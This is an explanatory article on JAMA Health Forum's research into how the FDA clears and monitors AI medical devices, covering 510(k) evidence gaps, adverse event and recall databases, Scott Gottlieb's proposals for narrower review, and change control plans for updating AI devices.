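# JAMA Health Forum and its research on the regulation of medical AI

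## The journal and the FDA rules that it studies

JAMA Health Forum is a peer-reviewed, open-access online journal of health policy. It belongs to the JAMA Network, the American Medical Association's family of medical journals. Since 2023 it has published several studies and opinion essays on how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what medical devices companies may sell in the United States, regulates devices that use artificial intelligence.

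This work has readers well outside medicine, partly because it links some of the FDA's scattered public records on these devices. The FDA keeps its decisions to allow devices onto the market in one database, complaints about them in another and recalls in a third. *FDA Oversight* (Sandalow, Adams and Loud, 2025) explains the rules to policymakers for the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank. It draws on the journal twice, for a figure on recalls and for a criticism by Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, that the agency interprets its powers over some software too broadly.

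### From website to journal

The journal began as an online "channel" of the same name, which the JAMA Network opened on 23 January 2020, according to Vanderbilt University Medical Center. The channel gathered health policy articles from the network's other journals and added commentary. O'Reilly reported at the time, in *New JAMA Network site offers daily insights on hot health care issues*, that the network's editors wanted material that would inform the debate about health care during the US presidential election.

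The pandemic arrived within weeks, and submissions rose sharply. By the end of the year the channel had published more than 100 pieces, and the network had announced that it would become a full journal. According to Strazewski's *How pandemic brought health policy questions into sharper focus*, the editors began taking research manuscripts in January 2021 and published the first peer-reviewed issue that May. John Ayanian, a physician at the University of Michigan, was the first editor, and Melinda Buntin, a health policy professor at Vanderbilt, was deputy editor. Buntin told Strazewski that the journal is proud to publish people from different parts of the political spectrum. On AI devices, its contributors do disagree about whether the FDA asks for too little or too much.

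Sandro Galea, a population health scientist, took over as editor in chief on 1 January 2025. The journal's articles were getting 2.8 million views a year, according to WashU's *Galea named editor of JAMA Health Forum*. Two days into the job, Galea recorded a podcast with Buntin and the new deputy editor, Julie Donohue, and JAMA Health Forum listed AI regulation first among the "emerging priorities" that the three discussed.

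Three kinds of article matter for this subject, and they differ in how strong they are as evidence. An original investigation is a full research paper, long enough to explain where the data came from and how the researchers coded them, so readers can challenge the method. A research letter also reports original data and is peer-reviewed, but it runs to only a page or two, which is enough to report a count but usually too little to rule out other explanations for a pattern. A JAMA Forum essay is a signed opinion piece with no new data. It may come from someone with inside knowledge of the FDA, and it's good evidence of what that person thinks and why, but its factual claims are only as strong as the sources it cites.

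### How an AI device reaches the market

Software becomes a medical device, in the legal sense, through what its maker intends it to do. If the purpose is to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent disease, the FDA has authority over it. Sandalow and colleagues give the example of a program that transcribes a doctor's notes. It would probably fall outside the FDA's remit, but if the same program starts suggesting diagnoses, that function could fall inside. (A 2016 law takes some software that advises clinicians back out again.)

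The FDA sorts devices by risk. Class I includes low-risk devices such as tongue depressors. Class II is for moderate-risk devices, including many that use AI. Class III is for devices that sustain life or could do serious harm if they fail.

A device's class largely determines its route to market. A class III device normally needs premarket approval (PMA), which requires robust clinical evidence that the device is safe and effective. A class II device usually goes through 510(k) clearance, in which the company shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, called the predicate. Low- or moderate-risk products with no predicate can use a third route, De Novo classification. The FDA creates a new device type and sets controls for it, and the device can then serve as a predicate for others.

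In practice, nearly all AI medical devices go through 510(k). RAPS (2025), the professional society for regulatory affairs, reported on a study of all 903 devices on the FDA's AI list as of August 2024. Of these, 877 had gone through 510(k) and 22 through De Novo.

Sandalow and colleagues imagine a startup whose software checks CT scans for lung nodules, small growths that are occasionally early cancers. The engineers train the software on many existing images, then look for a predicate, an older product to compare it with. The new tool must have the same intended use as the predicate, and any differences in technology must not raise new kinds of questions about safety or effectiveness. The company sends the FDA performance data, validation studies and an account of the differences. Reviewers may ask for more information or require the company to tone down its marketing claims. If they agree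 that the two products are equivalent, the startup can sell its software.

The company's performance data have to support a comparison between two products, and scans that hospitals already have on file are often enough for that. For example, it might run its software on 500 old scans (an invented number) on which radiologists have marked every nodule, count the nodules found and the false alarms, and report that the results are about as good as the predicate's. This is a test on real patients' data, but the software didn't affect anyone's care. No radiologist on a busy shift had to decide whether to believe it, and nobody learned whether the people whose nodules it caught did any better as a result. The 510(k) standard doesn't require anyone to find out. The predicate may itself have come to market by comparison with an older product, so a long chain of equivalent products can form without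 a trial of any of them.

Congress and the FDA designed the route this way, and companies that use it are not evading any requirement. Sandalow and colleagues write that clearance "does not imply endorsement or validation of clinical benefit". The FDA can ask for clinical data, and some companies volunteer it. The journal's study of 691 cleared devices examined how much of it they report. Prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time, seem to be rare. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched a trial registry and the medical literature for every AI device cleared by early December 2025 and linked only 34 of the 1,357 to a registered prospective trial. Such a search will miss unregistered studies, so 34 is probably an undercount, but the true number would have to be much higher to change the impression that these trials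 are rare.

In October 2025 Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA to exempt certain radiology software from the 510(k) requirement, including programs that detect abnormalities and programs that move urgent scans to the front of the queue. The exemption would have covered manufacturers that already held a clearance for that type of product. RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, objected that this would let entirely new products into clinics unreviewed, and pointed out that most imaging models had been trained only on old data. The FDA denied the petition in a letter dated 1 April 2026. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*, the agency cited uneven performance between devices, the risk of false results, and the limits of monitoring after sale. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* quotes the agency's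 remark that an earlier clearance may not show that a manufacturer is proficient in the processes used to develop the device.

Generative AI, which produces text or images and can answer the same question differently on different days, is even harder to compare with a predicate. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper that suggests a possible alternative, loosely modeled on how physicians qualify. A device would go through benchmark tests first, then some clinical confirmation before it reaches patients. Comments closed on 19 October. The paper is not binding, and for now the routes described above still apply.

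### What the public can see afterwards

Outsiders have four public sources of information on how a medical device reached the market and how it has performed since. Nearly all of the journal's research on AI devices uses some combination of these sources, so it has the same gaps.

The device names come from the FDA's list of AI devices. *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a guide by the consultancy IntuitionLabs, reports 1,614 entries in the version of 4 September 2026, the most recent of them a decision from 29 June. Other counts are similar. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, give more than 1,500 as of June, and Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, gives more than 1,600. The list is growing quickly, with 235 decisions from 2024 and 335 from 2025 in the September version. About three-quarters of all AI devices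 are for radiology.

The total is approximate. FDA staff build the list by searching public documents for AI-related terms, so it can miss a product whose paperwork never uses them. The agency also adds some devices late. In August 2024 the list had 950 entries, the number used in the journal's recall study, but the September 2026 version contains 996 decisions made up to that same day in August 2024. Two papers can therefore report different totals for the same date and both be correct. AI may also be only a small part of a listed device. Of the 903 products in the study that RAPS described, 664 were pure software. The rest were physical devices containing AI software, such as an ultrasound probe, and a fault in one of these may have nothing to do with the AI.

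The public learns about the evidence behind a clearance from a decision summary, which is much shorter than the company's application. The FDA warns, in a passage that IntuitionLabs quotes, that these summaries "do not include most of the information" that an application may contain. If a summary doesn't mention a clinical study, or the age and sex of the patients whose scans were used in the test, the FDA's reviewers may still have seen that information. Readers can fairly complain that doctors and hospitals aren't given this information, but the summary alone can't show that a device wasn't tested.

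FDA collects reports of device problems in MAUDE, the Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience database. Manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must report suspected device-related deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. Patients and clinicians may also report, but few do. FDA receives over two million reports a year about devices of all kinds, according to its *MDR Data Files*.

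FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* tells readers not to use report counts as rates or to compare devices. Many events go unreported, no one may have checked whether the device was to blame, and the database doesn't record how often people use each product. If one nodule detector has 200 reports and a rival has ten, the first may be worse, or twenty times as many hospitals may have bought it.

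AI adds another difficulty, because software can become less accurate without any single incident to report. If a hospital replaces its CT scanner and the new images look slightly different, software that used to find 90 nodules in 100 might find only 80. Each extra miss looks like an ordinary one that a radiologist could also make. Afdideh and colleagues make the general point that a gradual loss of accuracy is not a reportable event. They cite Babic and colleagues, who reviewed 943 adverse events across 823 AI devices from 2010 to 2023 and judged the reporting system "insufficient" for assessing whether such devices are safe and effective. A low number of reports is therefore weak evidence that an AI device works well.

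Even the reports that the FDA does receive can be poor. Kenner (2026), in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm*, describes a study in the medical journal The BMJ of "summary reports", in which a company bundles several incidents into one filing. The FDA said it had ended its main summary reporting program in 2019, but it kept granting exemptions without making them public. Companies identified no problem with the device or its use in 57 percent of the summary reports, and in 11 percent they wrongly gave the number of incidents as one, which hid nearly 12,000 incidents. The study covered medical devices in general, and how many of the missing incidents involved AI is unknown.

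The FDA is replacing MAUDE. On 11 March 2026 it launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System, a single system for reports on everything it regulates, and planned to move device reports into it by the end of May. The move seems to have been delayed, or at least MAUDE was still running after it, since The Capitol Forum's *Capitol Forum Analysis of June MAUDE Data* (2026), from mid-July, still describes MAUDE as updated monthly. In its briefing *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), the law firm Morgan Lewis expects the new system to reach back to 1986, while MAUDE's search covers ten years, and to let users sort and graph the results. The duty to report hasn't changed, however, so the reports will have the same flaws.

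The last source is the recall database. According to the FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle (TPLC) Data Sources and Disclaimers*, it lists "classified" recalls since November 2002, meaning those that the FDA has graded by how dangerous the fault is. The grades run in the opposite order to the device classes, so a class I recall is the most serious. A recall is stronger evidence than a MAUDE report, because someone has concluded that the product needed correcting or removing. But a fault has to be noticed before it can lead to a recall, and a slow loss of accuracy is easy to miss. The FDA merges its recall, complaint and clearance records into one database, but it groups them by generic type of device and gives counts of submissions and recalls without any measure of how well a company tested its product. To find out whether less thoroughly tested AI devices are recalled more often, researchers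 have to match the individual summaries to recalls device by device.

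## The argument that AI devices are cleared on too little evidence

Two groups of researchers have argued in JAMA Health Forum that the FDA lets AI devices onto the market without enough evidence that they work in practice. One group, led by the oncologist Ravi Parikh, read the public decision summaries of 691 devices and recorded the evidence in each. The other group wrote the research letter *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025). That group includes Tinglong Dai, a business professor at Johns Hopkins, Joseph Ross, a physician at Yale, and Joshua Sharfstein, formerly the FDA's second-in-command.

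Critics argue that a 510(k) comparison doesn't show whether doctors make better decisions with the software, or whether it works as well in a hospital with different machines and patients. Parikh's group worry that small risks can add up over a chain of predicate devices. This is a greater concern with AI because software that learned from one hospital's patients may do worse on another's.

Optometry Times' *Study suggests association between publicly traded companies selling AI-enabled medical devices* (2025) quotes Dai's summary of the argument, "if AI hasn't been tested on people, then people become the test". The summary slightly oversimplifies, since tests on old scans use real people's data.

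Lunde cites the Epic Sepsis Model as a cautionary example. This program for spotting sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) had reached more than half of US hospitals. Outside researchers found that it missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients. The FDA had not cleared the program, so its poor performance isn't a failure of the 510(k) route. The example is a good argument for independent testing of software on new patients, but the researchers found the problem using existing hospital records, so such a test doesn't have to be a prospective trial.

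### What the summaries of 691 devices contained

Parikh's group published their study in September 2025. It covered every AI device on the FDA's list that was cleared between September 1995 and July 2023. They collected the decision summaries from the FDA's databases, then used each device's submission number to look for recalls and for problem reports in MAUDE. They also searched two medical literature indexes for papers about each device.

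Three of the researchers wrote a codebook explaining what to look for and how to record it. Six people applied it to the summaries and took their disagreements to regular meetings with Parikh. They noted whether each summary gave a study design, whether the data were retrospective or prospective, how many patients and sites took part, and which measures of accuracy the company gave. They also looked for results on what happened to patients, such as survival, and for results broken down by sex, age, race or similar factors. The study calls such a breakdown a bias assessment.

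Of the 691 summaries, 323 (46.7%) gave no study design and 660 (95.5%) gave no demographic information about the patients. Only 166 gave the device's sensitivity, the share of real cases that it detects, and 152 gave its specificity, the share of people without the condition that it correctly identifies. Among summaries that gave a sample size, the median was 300. Six devices had data from a randomized trial, and three had data on patient outcomes.

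The percentages in the abstract have different denominators. The six randomized trials are given as 1.6%, which is their share of the 368 devices whose summaries named a study design. Their share of all 691 devices is 0.9%. The 53 devices with prospective studies are given as 7.7%, which is their share of all 691. Among the 305 devices whose summaries gave the timing of data collection, the share is 17%.

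Some of the paper's counts are also inconsistent. The key points box lists 385 summaries with no training sample size, but the abstract lists 368, and only 368 matches the 53.3% given in both. The paper counts three devices with patient outcomes, yet its comparison of older and newer devices includes 33 with "clinical outcomes". That category also covers efficiency and cost, but only five devices had efficiency data, which explains little of the difference. The recall totals also differ slightly. The paper puts all 691 devices in class II, although three of them went through PMA, normally the class III route. These inconsistencies don't change the main finding that most summaries leave out a lot, but they make the exact figures less reliable.

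In 2021 the FDA called for more openness about AI devices and closer attention to bias and safety, so Parikh's group compared devices cleared before that year with later ones.

| Summary or device had | Cleared before 2021 (437 devices) | Cleared in 2021 or later (254 devices) |
|---|---|---|
| Bias assessment | 2.5% | 19.3% |
| Test data available online | 1.6% | 28.4% |
| Timing of data collection | 39.4% | 52.4% |
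| Efficacy results | 23.8% | 35.8% |
| Safety assessment results | 36.8% | 13.4% |
| A related peer-reviewed paper | 43.7% | 31.9% |

Companies became much more likely to check for bias and to share data, but the proportion of devices with safety results fell by almost two-thirds. One possible reason is that the paper's examples of safety assessments include electrical safety and biocompatibility tests, which make sense for a heart monitor but not for a program that reads scans. If more of the newer devices were pure software, the proportion would fall even if nobody had become less careful. This is only a guess, because the study doesn't separate software from hardware. The drop in published papers may be partly because researchers have had longer to write about older devices.

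Parikh's group found no difference between the two periods in the balance of prospective and retrospective studies, which is the most telling result for the argument about evidence. Companies were disclosing more about their tests, but there's no sign that they were running stronger ones.

The group also found 489 MAUDE reports on 36 of the devices: 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. They acknowledge that reports were less common than for other 510(k) devices, such as surgical and implanted ones, but take the low number as a reason to doubt the reporting system. They may well be right, given how MAUDE works. But if a high count would suggest bad devices and a low count suggests bad monitoring, the count is weak evidence for either.

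### Two wider counts

Two studies in other journals looked for the same kind of evidence and also found little. One is the study of 903 devices that RAPS described, *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025). They found clinical performance studies, which test how well a device diagnoses or predicts, for 505 of the devices (55.9%). For another 218, the documents stated that the company had done no such study, and for the remaining 180 the documents were unclear.

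Even the 505 studies are hard to judge. The documents didn't give the design of 259 of them. Of the rest, 193 were retrospective, 41 were prospective without randomization and 12 were randomized. Fewer than a third had separate results for men and women, and fewer than a quarter had them for different age groups. A hospital that mostly treats people over 75 usually couldn't tell from these documents how well a device works for its patients.

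Lunde's count is starker, with only 34 of 1,357 devices linked to a registered trial. Of those 34, only 12 had posted results, and three had a trial that mainly measured something patients would notice, such as survival, serious illness or quality of life. In 28 of the 34 trials, the main measure was accuracy or another indirect one. Radiology had three registered trials for 1,059 devices, while cardiology had 12 for 126.

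The title *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* is too strong. Lunde found the registered trials through links on the FDA's own summary pages, so the search could easily miss a trial that a company ran later or didn't mention there. A separate automated search of the medical literature for outcome studies may have caught some of these. Trials that measured deaths as a secondary question didn't count. Lunde also had no comparison group of devices without AI, so it remains unclear whether AI devices are any worse than the rest.

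The counts depend heavily on the method. In an earlier count, reported by Medical Economics, researchers found 148 prospectively validated devices and 22 validated in randomized trials, well above the figures from both Windecker and Parikh, even though the FDA's list was shorter at the time. Researchers seem to disagree about what qualifies as prospective. Still, no count exceeds a few dozen randomized trials, and RSNA, the radiologists' society, which has no obvious reason to disparage imaging software, told the FDA that prospective trials of AI devices remain "relatively lacking".

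### What a gap in a summary can prove

The main objection to all this is that FDA reviewers see far more than the public does, which is also the reason for the FDA's own warning about summaries. Researchers in this field accept the point. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*, which used the same kind of records, acknowledges that its authors "cannot determine the totality of evidence considered by FDA reviewers".

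Parikh's group reply that most data on safety and efficacy ought to be in the summaries, because the summaries exist to inform the public. Federal rules partly support this view. The eCFR's *Content and format of a 510(k) summary* requires enough detail for readers to understand why the FDA found the device equivalent to its predicate. If the application included clinical tests that bear on that decision, the summary must discuss them and, where applicable, describe the people tested and any harm they suffered. But the rule requires only a "brief discussion", and a company might reasonably class a test on stored scans as nonclinical.

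So it depends on what is missing. A summary can easily leave out the patients' race or the number of hospitals, and the 95.5% figure is weak evidence that the FDA never saw such details. It is much harder to believe that many companies ran a randomized trial and then failed to mention it, since the rule requires them to and a good trial helps to sell the product. The 218 devices in Windecker's study are the best answer to the objection, because there the documents weren't silent: they stated that there was no clinical study. (Some of these devices may still have gone through tests on stored images under another name.)

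Lunde concedes that a lack of published evidence doesn't prove poor oversight, but points out that it leaves hospitals and patients unable to judge for themselves whether a device improves care. This problem exists whatever the confidential files contain, and it would be fairly easy to fix. In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, which includes a sample 510(k) summary with a "model card", a short standard description of an AI system. The agency then put the final version on the lower-priority list of its plans for fiscal year 2026.

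### The proposed remedies

To get better evidence, Lee and colleagues propose that the FDA require prospective evaluation before it clears a device, or issue clearances that lapse unless the company produces confirming data. In an interview with MedTech Dive, Dai suggested that the agency might revoke a clearance after five years if the company still had no public clinical data or other proof that the device works in practice.

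Under the first rule, a startup with a lung nodule detector would have to run the software in working hospitals before selling it. Under the second, it could start selling immediately and collect the evidence from its early customers. The second rule is easier on small companies and gets useful tools to patients sooner, but the early patients bear the risk if the tool turns out to be poor. Lunde also warns that a version may be obsolete by the time its trial ends, and a five-year period could outlast several versions. Lee and colleagues don't explain what would happen to later devices that had used a lapsed one as their predicate.

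Parikh's group want the FDA to consider a dedicated system for AI devices, with stricter standards for study design and disclosure, but they don't specify the standards. Lunde proposes specific standards in three stages modeled on drug development. Before clearance, a company would test its device on existing data from a diverse set of patients and publish the patients' demographics. Around the time of clearance, it would run a prospective study of at least 500 people in normal clinical work to check safety and ease of use. After clearance, it would run a trial of at least 2,000 people at several centers to measure patient outcomes.

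Both groups also want closer monitoring after sale. Parikh's group suggest that researchers and regulators agree on what counts as harm from AI, such as a missed diagnosis or an unnecessary biopsy, and then search for it automatically, perhaps in patients' electronic records. This would help with the gradual loss of accuracy that MAUDE is bad at catching. The American Hospital Association has made a more modest request for a reporting form with room for AI-specific problems. Manufacturers resist a separate system. According to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*, the trade group AdvaMed told the FDA to rely on the quality rules that already require companies to handle complaints and correct faults. Those rules share MAUDE's weakness, because they work best when somebody notices a fault and complains.

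### Does every imaging tool need an outcome trial?

Probably not, and for some tools even Lunde's large final trial would be too small to give an answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of people scanned have lung cancer, and that radiologists find 80% of the cancers on their own and 90% with the software. Among 1,000 people scanned, ten would have cancer, and radiologists would find one more of those cancers with the software. If finding a cancer early saves a life one time in five, the software prevents one death for every 5,000 people scanned. In a trial of 2,000 people, half of them scanned with the software, the expected difference would be 0.2 deaths, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

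A more practical trial would measure results closer to the software's job, such as cancers found, needless biopsies, or hours until treatment. If other research has shown that finding these cancers early saves lives, it may be enough to show that radiologists find more of them with the software. A prospective study of this kind would still answer the main complaint about retrospective tests, because doctors would be using the software on real patients. In Lunde's count, though, most of these measures would be indirect.

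It is harder to decide which devices need more evidence than this. Neither of the journal's two groups sets a threshold. Lunde wants companies to register prospective trials for all class II and III AI devices before clearance, but didn't record the devices' risk class or how independently they work. Risk class isn't much help anyway, since nearly all AI devices are in class II. Windecker and colleagues found six implants among their 903 devices, and all six had come through 510(k), the same route as software that takes measurements from a scan.

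The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI offers a more useful way to sort devices. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the agency would consider how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. The Chamber, a business lobby that worries about delays to useful products, supports the idea. If the FDA applied these two criteria to all AI devices, a program that sharpens an image before a radiologist reads it might need only good accuracy data. A program that declares scans normal, so that no radiologist looks at them, would need a prospective trial.

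## The argument for narrower review before sale

Scott Gottlieb, who headed the FDA from 2017 to 2019, also wants the agency to sort AI tools by risk, but mainly so that it can review fewer of them before sale. He argued this in four JAMA Forum essays between June 2023 and February 2025. His proposals changed from a testing method, to a new law, to a wider exemption that the FDA could grant by itself.

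By the time the last of these essays appeared, Gottlieb was a partner at the venture capital firm New Enterprise Associates and a board member of Tempus AI and Illumina, according to MedTech Dive. Tempus sells AI tools for medicine and Illumina makes DNA sequencers, so lighter rules could help both. In December 2023, he reported no conflicts of interest to the journal. In June 2026, he disclosed in *Making the FDA Great Again* that he was paid for serving on the boards of Tempus, Illumina, Pfizer, UnitedHealth Group and Xaira Therapeutics. These interests are a reason to check his claims carefully, but they don't make him wrong, and few people know the agency better.

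### From past cases to a new law

In the June 2023 essay, Gottlieb and Silvis argued that regulators can't take a neural network apart to see how it reaches a result, so the best test in a trial of reasonable size may be to run the software on past cases with known outcomes. For example, the FDA could test a program that predicts whether cancer will return by comparing its predictions for patients treated ten years ago with what happened to them. The agency would also set criteria for training data, which should be reliable, follow patients for long enough and represent the whole population.

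Such a test is quick and inexpensive, and it can show whether a prediction is accurate. But Parikh's group and Lee's group both find this kind of retrospective test insufficient.

*Strategies for Regulating Disruptive Medical Technologies* (Gottlieb, 2023) draws on cases from Gottlieb's time at the FDA. When the agency cleared the Apple Watch's heart monitor in 2018, it gave weight to Apple's work in validating the device and didn't insist on examining it in detail. Gottlieb calls this a "firm-based approach," in which companies that validate their products well and monitor them closely after sale face lighter review beforehand. For DNA sequencing tests, the FDA let developers check their results against public databases that it recognized. A shared set of test scans might serve the same purpose for imaging software, though Gottlieb doesn't propose one.

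His other example, stem cell clinics, helps his case less. In 2018 the FDA chose to leave some low-risk procedures alone so that its staff could concentrate on dangerous ones, and Gottlieb recommends the same for AI. But by his own account, the agency had earlier left almost the whole field alone, and hundreds of clinics opened, many making unsubstantiated claims. The FDA then had to impose rules on an established industry, which he describes as one of its hardest tasks.

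In a July 2024 essay, Gottlieb asked Congress to act. Dr. Jayne (2024) summarizes the essay in *EPtalk by Dr. Jayne 7/18/24*, a column on the health technology site HIStalk. Gottlieb wanted the FDA to oversee the methods a company uses to develop and validate its technology, and presented the VALID Act as a way to do this. In a LinkedIn post, *Congress must adopt a more modern policy scheme for advancing medical AI*, he called the act a "novel blueprint".

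The VALID Act was a bill about laboratory tests, such as tests on blood or tissue. Its sponsors first introduced it in 2020 and again in 2021, according to Mittleman (2023), and another version followed in 2023 (U.S. Congress, *VALID Act of 2023*). The FDA would still have reviewed high-risk tests individually. Exponent's *VALID Act Could Create New Category* explains the "technology certification" that the bill would have created for many other tests. A developer would submit one representative test, and if the FDA accepted its design and clinical validity, the developer would have an easier route to market for other tests using the same technology.

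For AI, this might mean that a company with a good lung nodule detector could get its methods certified, then sell a liver tumor detector without a separate application, which would save a lot of time. But the company might have excellent lung scans and poor liver scans to train on, and the FDA might not find out before hospitals did.

Pew Charitable Trusts' *Diagnostic Test Regulation Should Rank High on Agenda of New Congress* (2021) made this objection to the original bill, under which data on one test could allow an unlimited number of others to be sold. The FDA had a similar doubt about relying on earlier clearances when it denied Harrison.ai's petition. Certification would be somewhat safer than the exemption Harrison.ai wanted, because the agency would at least examine the company's methods.

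The VALID Act never came up for a vote, according to Dark Daily. Gottlieb isn't alone in wanting new legislation. Bloomberg Law's *Lawmakers Urged to Update FDA Authorities to Keep Up With AI* (2025) quotes an executive of the AI company Viz.ai, who told a House hearing that the FDA isn't really designed to evaluate this technology.

### The exemption for decision support software

Gottlieb (2025), in *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine*, made a request that the FDA could meet without Congress. It concerns clinical decision support software, which gives clinicians information or recommendations. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts such software from device regulation if it meets four conditions:

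- It doesn't analyze medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
- It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results or treatment guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not a patient.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that he or she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

A program that suggests several cholesterol drugs based on a blood test, and shows the guideline it used, can qualify for exemption from FDA review, but a lung nodule detector can't because it analyzes images. Most AI devices on the FDA's list are for radiology, so they would still need review even if Gottlieb got everything he asked for in this essay.

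While Gottlieb was commissioner, the FDA planned to exempt tools that explained their recommendations, or that gave information without explicitly recommending a treatment. He wants the agency to return to this approach. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, describes the guidance documents before the 2022 version as drafts, so the FDA would be returning to a policy it had proposed but never made final.

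The FDA's final guidance of September 2022 was stricter. Software counted as a device if it gave one specific answer instead of a list of options, calculated a patient's risk of a particular disease, or was meant to help clinicians make urgent decisions. The FDA was worried about "automation bias", people's tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestions, which it believes gets worse when they have little time to think.

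Gottlieb fears that these rules could keep AI out of electronic medical records (EMRs). A useful AI tool would analyze a patient's scans, lab results and consultation notes together and detect things that a busy doctor might miss. He reads the 2022 guidance to mean that the FDA would call this tool a device, because it combines so many sources and a clinician may be unable to follow its reasoning. If the tool is part of the EMR software, the "entire EMR" might become a device too, so EMR companies would leave the tool out. They had long avoided this problem by letting other firms sell regulated software as separate modules, but Gottlieb argues that a separate module is a poor substitute when the tool's value comes from analyzing the whole record.

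Gottlieb's claim about the entire record is the weakest step in his argument. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that when a product combines device functions with other functions, the agency assesses the safety and effectiveness of the device function. A health-record company might need clearance for its AI feature, but not for its appointment calendar. Several of the FDA's examples of exempt software also read the patient's record, so building a tool into the record doesn't make it a device. Gottlieb's practical worry is still reasonable, because a company that has never sold a regulated product might well drop a feature to avoid becoming a device manufacturer.

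Gottlieb supports the case for integration with a study of GPT-4, a model now several generations old. The chatbot reasoned better than the physicians in the study, but physicians who could consult it didn't make significantly better decisions. Gottlieb blames this partly on the chatbot being in a portal separate from the medical record. He may be right, but the result is also a reason to test how clinicians use a tool. Gottlieb wants the FDA to focus on how software presents its analysis, not on how clinicians would use it.

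Under his proposal, tools that add to a clinician's information without making autonomous diagnoses or treatment decisions would skip review before sale if they met FDA criteria for design and validation. The FDA would then use evidence from real clinics to check that the tools improve decisions.

### Deference, and a sepsis alarm

Aaron Kesselheim, a professor of medicine at Harvard, takes nearly the opposite view. Kesselheim told Craven (2025), in *Gottlieb: FDA CDS AI classification ‘at odds’ with 21st Century Cures*, that the FDA should oversee all AI tools used in health care delivery because so little is known about how AI affects medical decisions. Kesselheim added that companies should welcome the oversight, since physicians and patients would trust products more if the FDA had reviewed their data.

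Doctors could plausibly defer too much to software, because a doctor who has two minutes to decide on a treatment can't read the studies behind a recommendation. But the FDA offers little evidence for this danger. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), by Cooley, another law firm, points out that the agency cites only one paper, from a 2004 aeronautics conference.

Critics of the exemption have better evidence that inaccurate software can spread widely without review. MedTech Dive notes that the FDA issued its 2022 guidance after researchers found that the Epic Sepsis Model predicted sepsis poorly. Epic released a new version the same year. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, using scores the software produced during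 routine care.

The new version beat the old one at every site. When the researchers set it to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the original. Roughly three-quarters or more of the flagged patients were still false alarms. The score needed to catch 60% of cases varied across sites from 14 to 37 out of 100, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get very different results.

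Both sides can use this study. Epic improved its product substantially, and when the new version was right, it typically flagged patients 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. Patients could die if a tool like that were delayed. But Wong and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had tested the new version independently at several centers, although 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025. More than 100 health care organizations were still using the original. Gottlieb's plan depends on evidence from real clinics, and in this case that evidence took about four years to arrive. The false alarms also suggest a risk that clinicians will learn to ignore the software, which is a different problem from automation bias.

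AI diagnosis has improved greatly since the GPT-4 study. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of a system that works through a case step by step (Reuters, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*, 2026). On 304 very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the system was right 83% of the time. Generalist physicians scored 36% with textbooks and internet searches and 22% without, according to a Korean news report (박, *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, 2026). On emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

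These results strengthen Gottlieb's argument that delay has a downside, since patients may be missing out on better diagnoses. But the study described in EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) used simulated cases and did not establish patient outcomes. Somebody had already turned each patient's illness into a clear written record. The published cases were also very hard and included few people with minor illnesses, so they can't show how often the system would suspect a rare disease in someone with a cold. The physicians worked without the system, so their scores don't show whether they would catch its mistakes. In hospitals, specialists would usually handle cases this difficult. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at a Boston hospital.

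### Updates without a new application

Gottlieb's idea of approving a company's methods in advance already exists in a limited form. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets a company make certain updates to an AI device without applying again, if the FDA has authorized the plan. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026), a research letter in JAMA Health Forum, found that only 43 (5.4%) of 794 AI devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025 had one.

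Take the nodule detector that became less accurate when a hospital replaced its CT scanner. The company wants to retrain it on images from the new scanner. Its plan would have four elements:

- The modification list names the permitted change, which here is retraining on images from new scanners, with no change in the software's purpose.
- The modification protocol sets out the method and the pass mark. The company might have to keep test patients out of the training data, and find at least 90% of nodules on both old and new scanners.
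- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks. Retraining might make the software worse on old scanners, for example, and the company would explain how its tests guard against that.
- The notification plan covers how hospitals will learn about the update, perhaps through revised instructions and a message on the screen.

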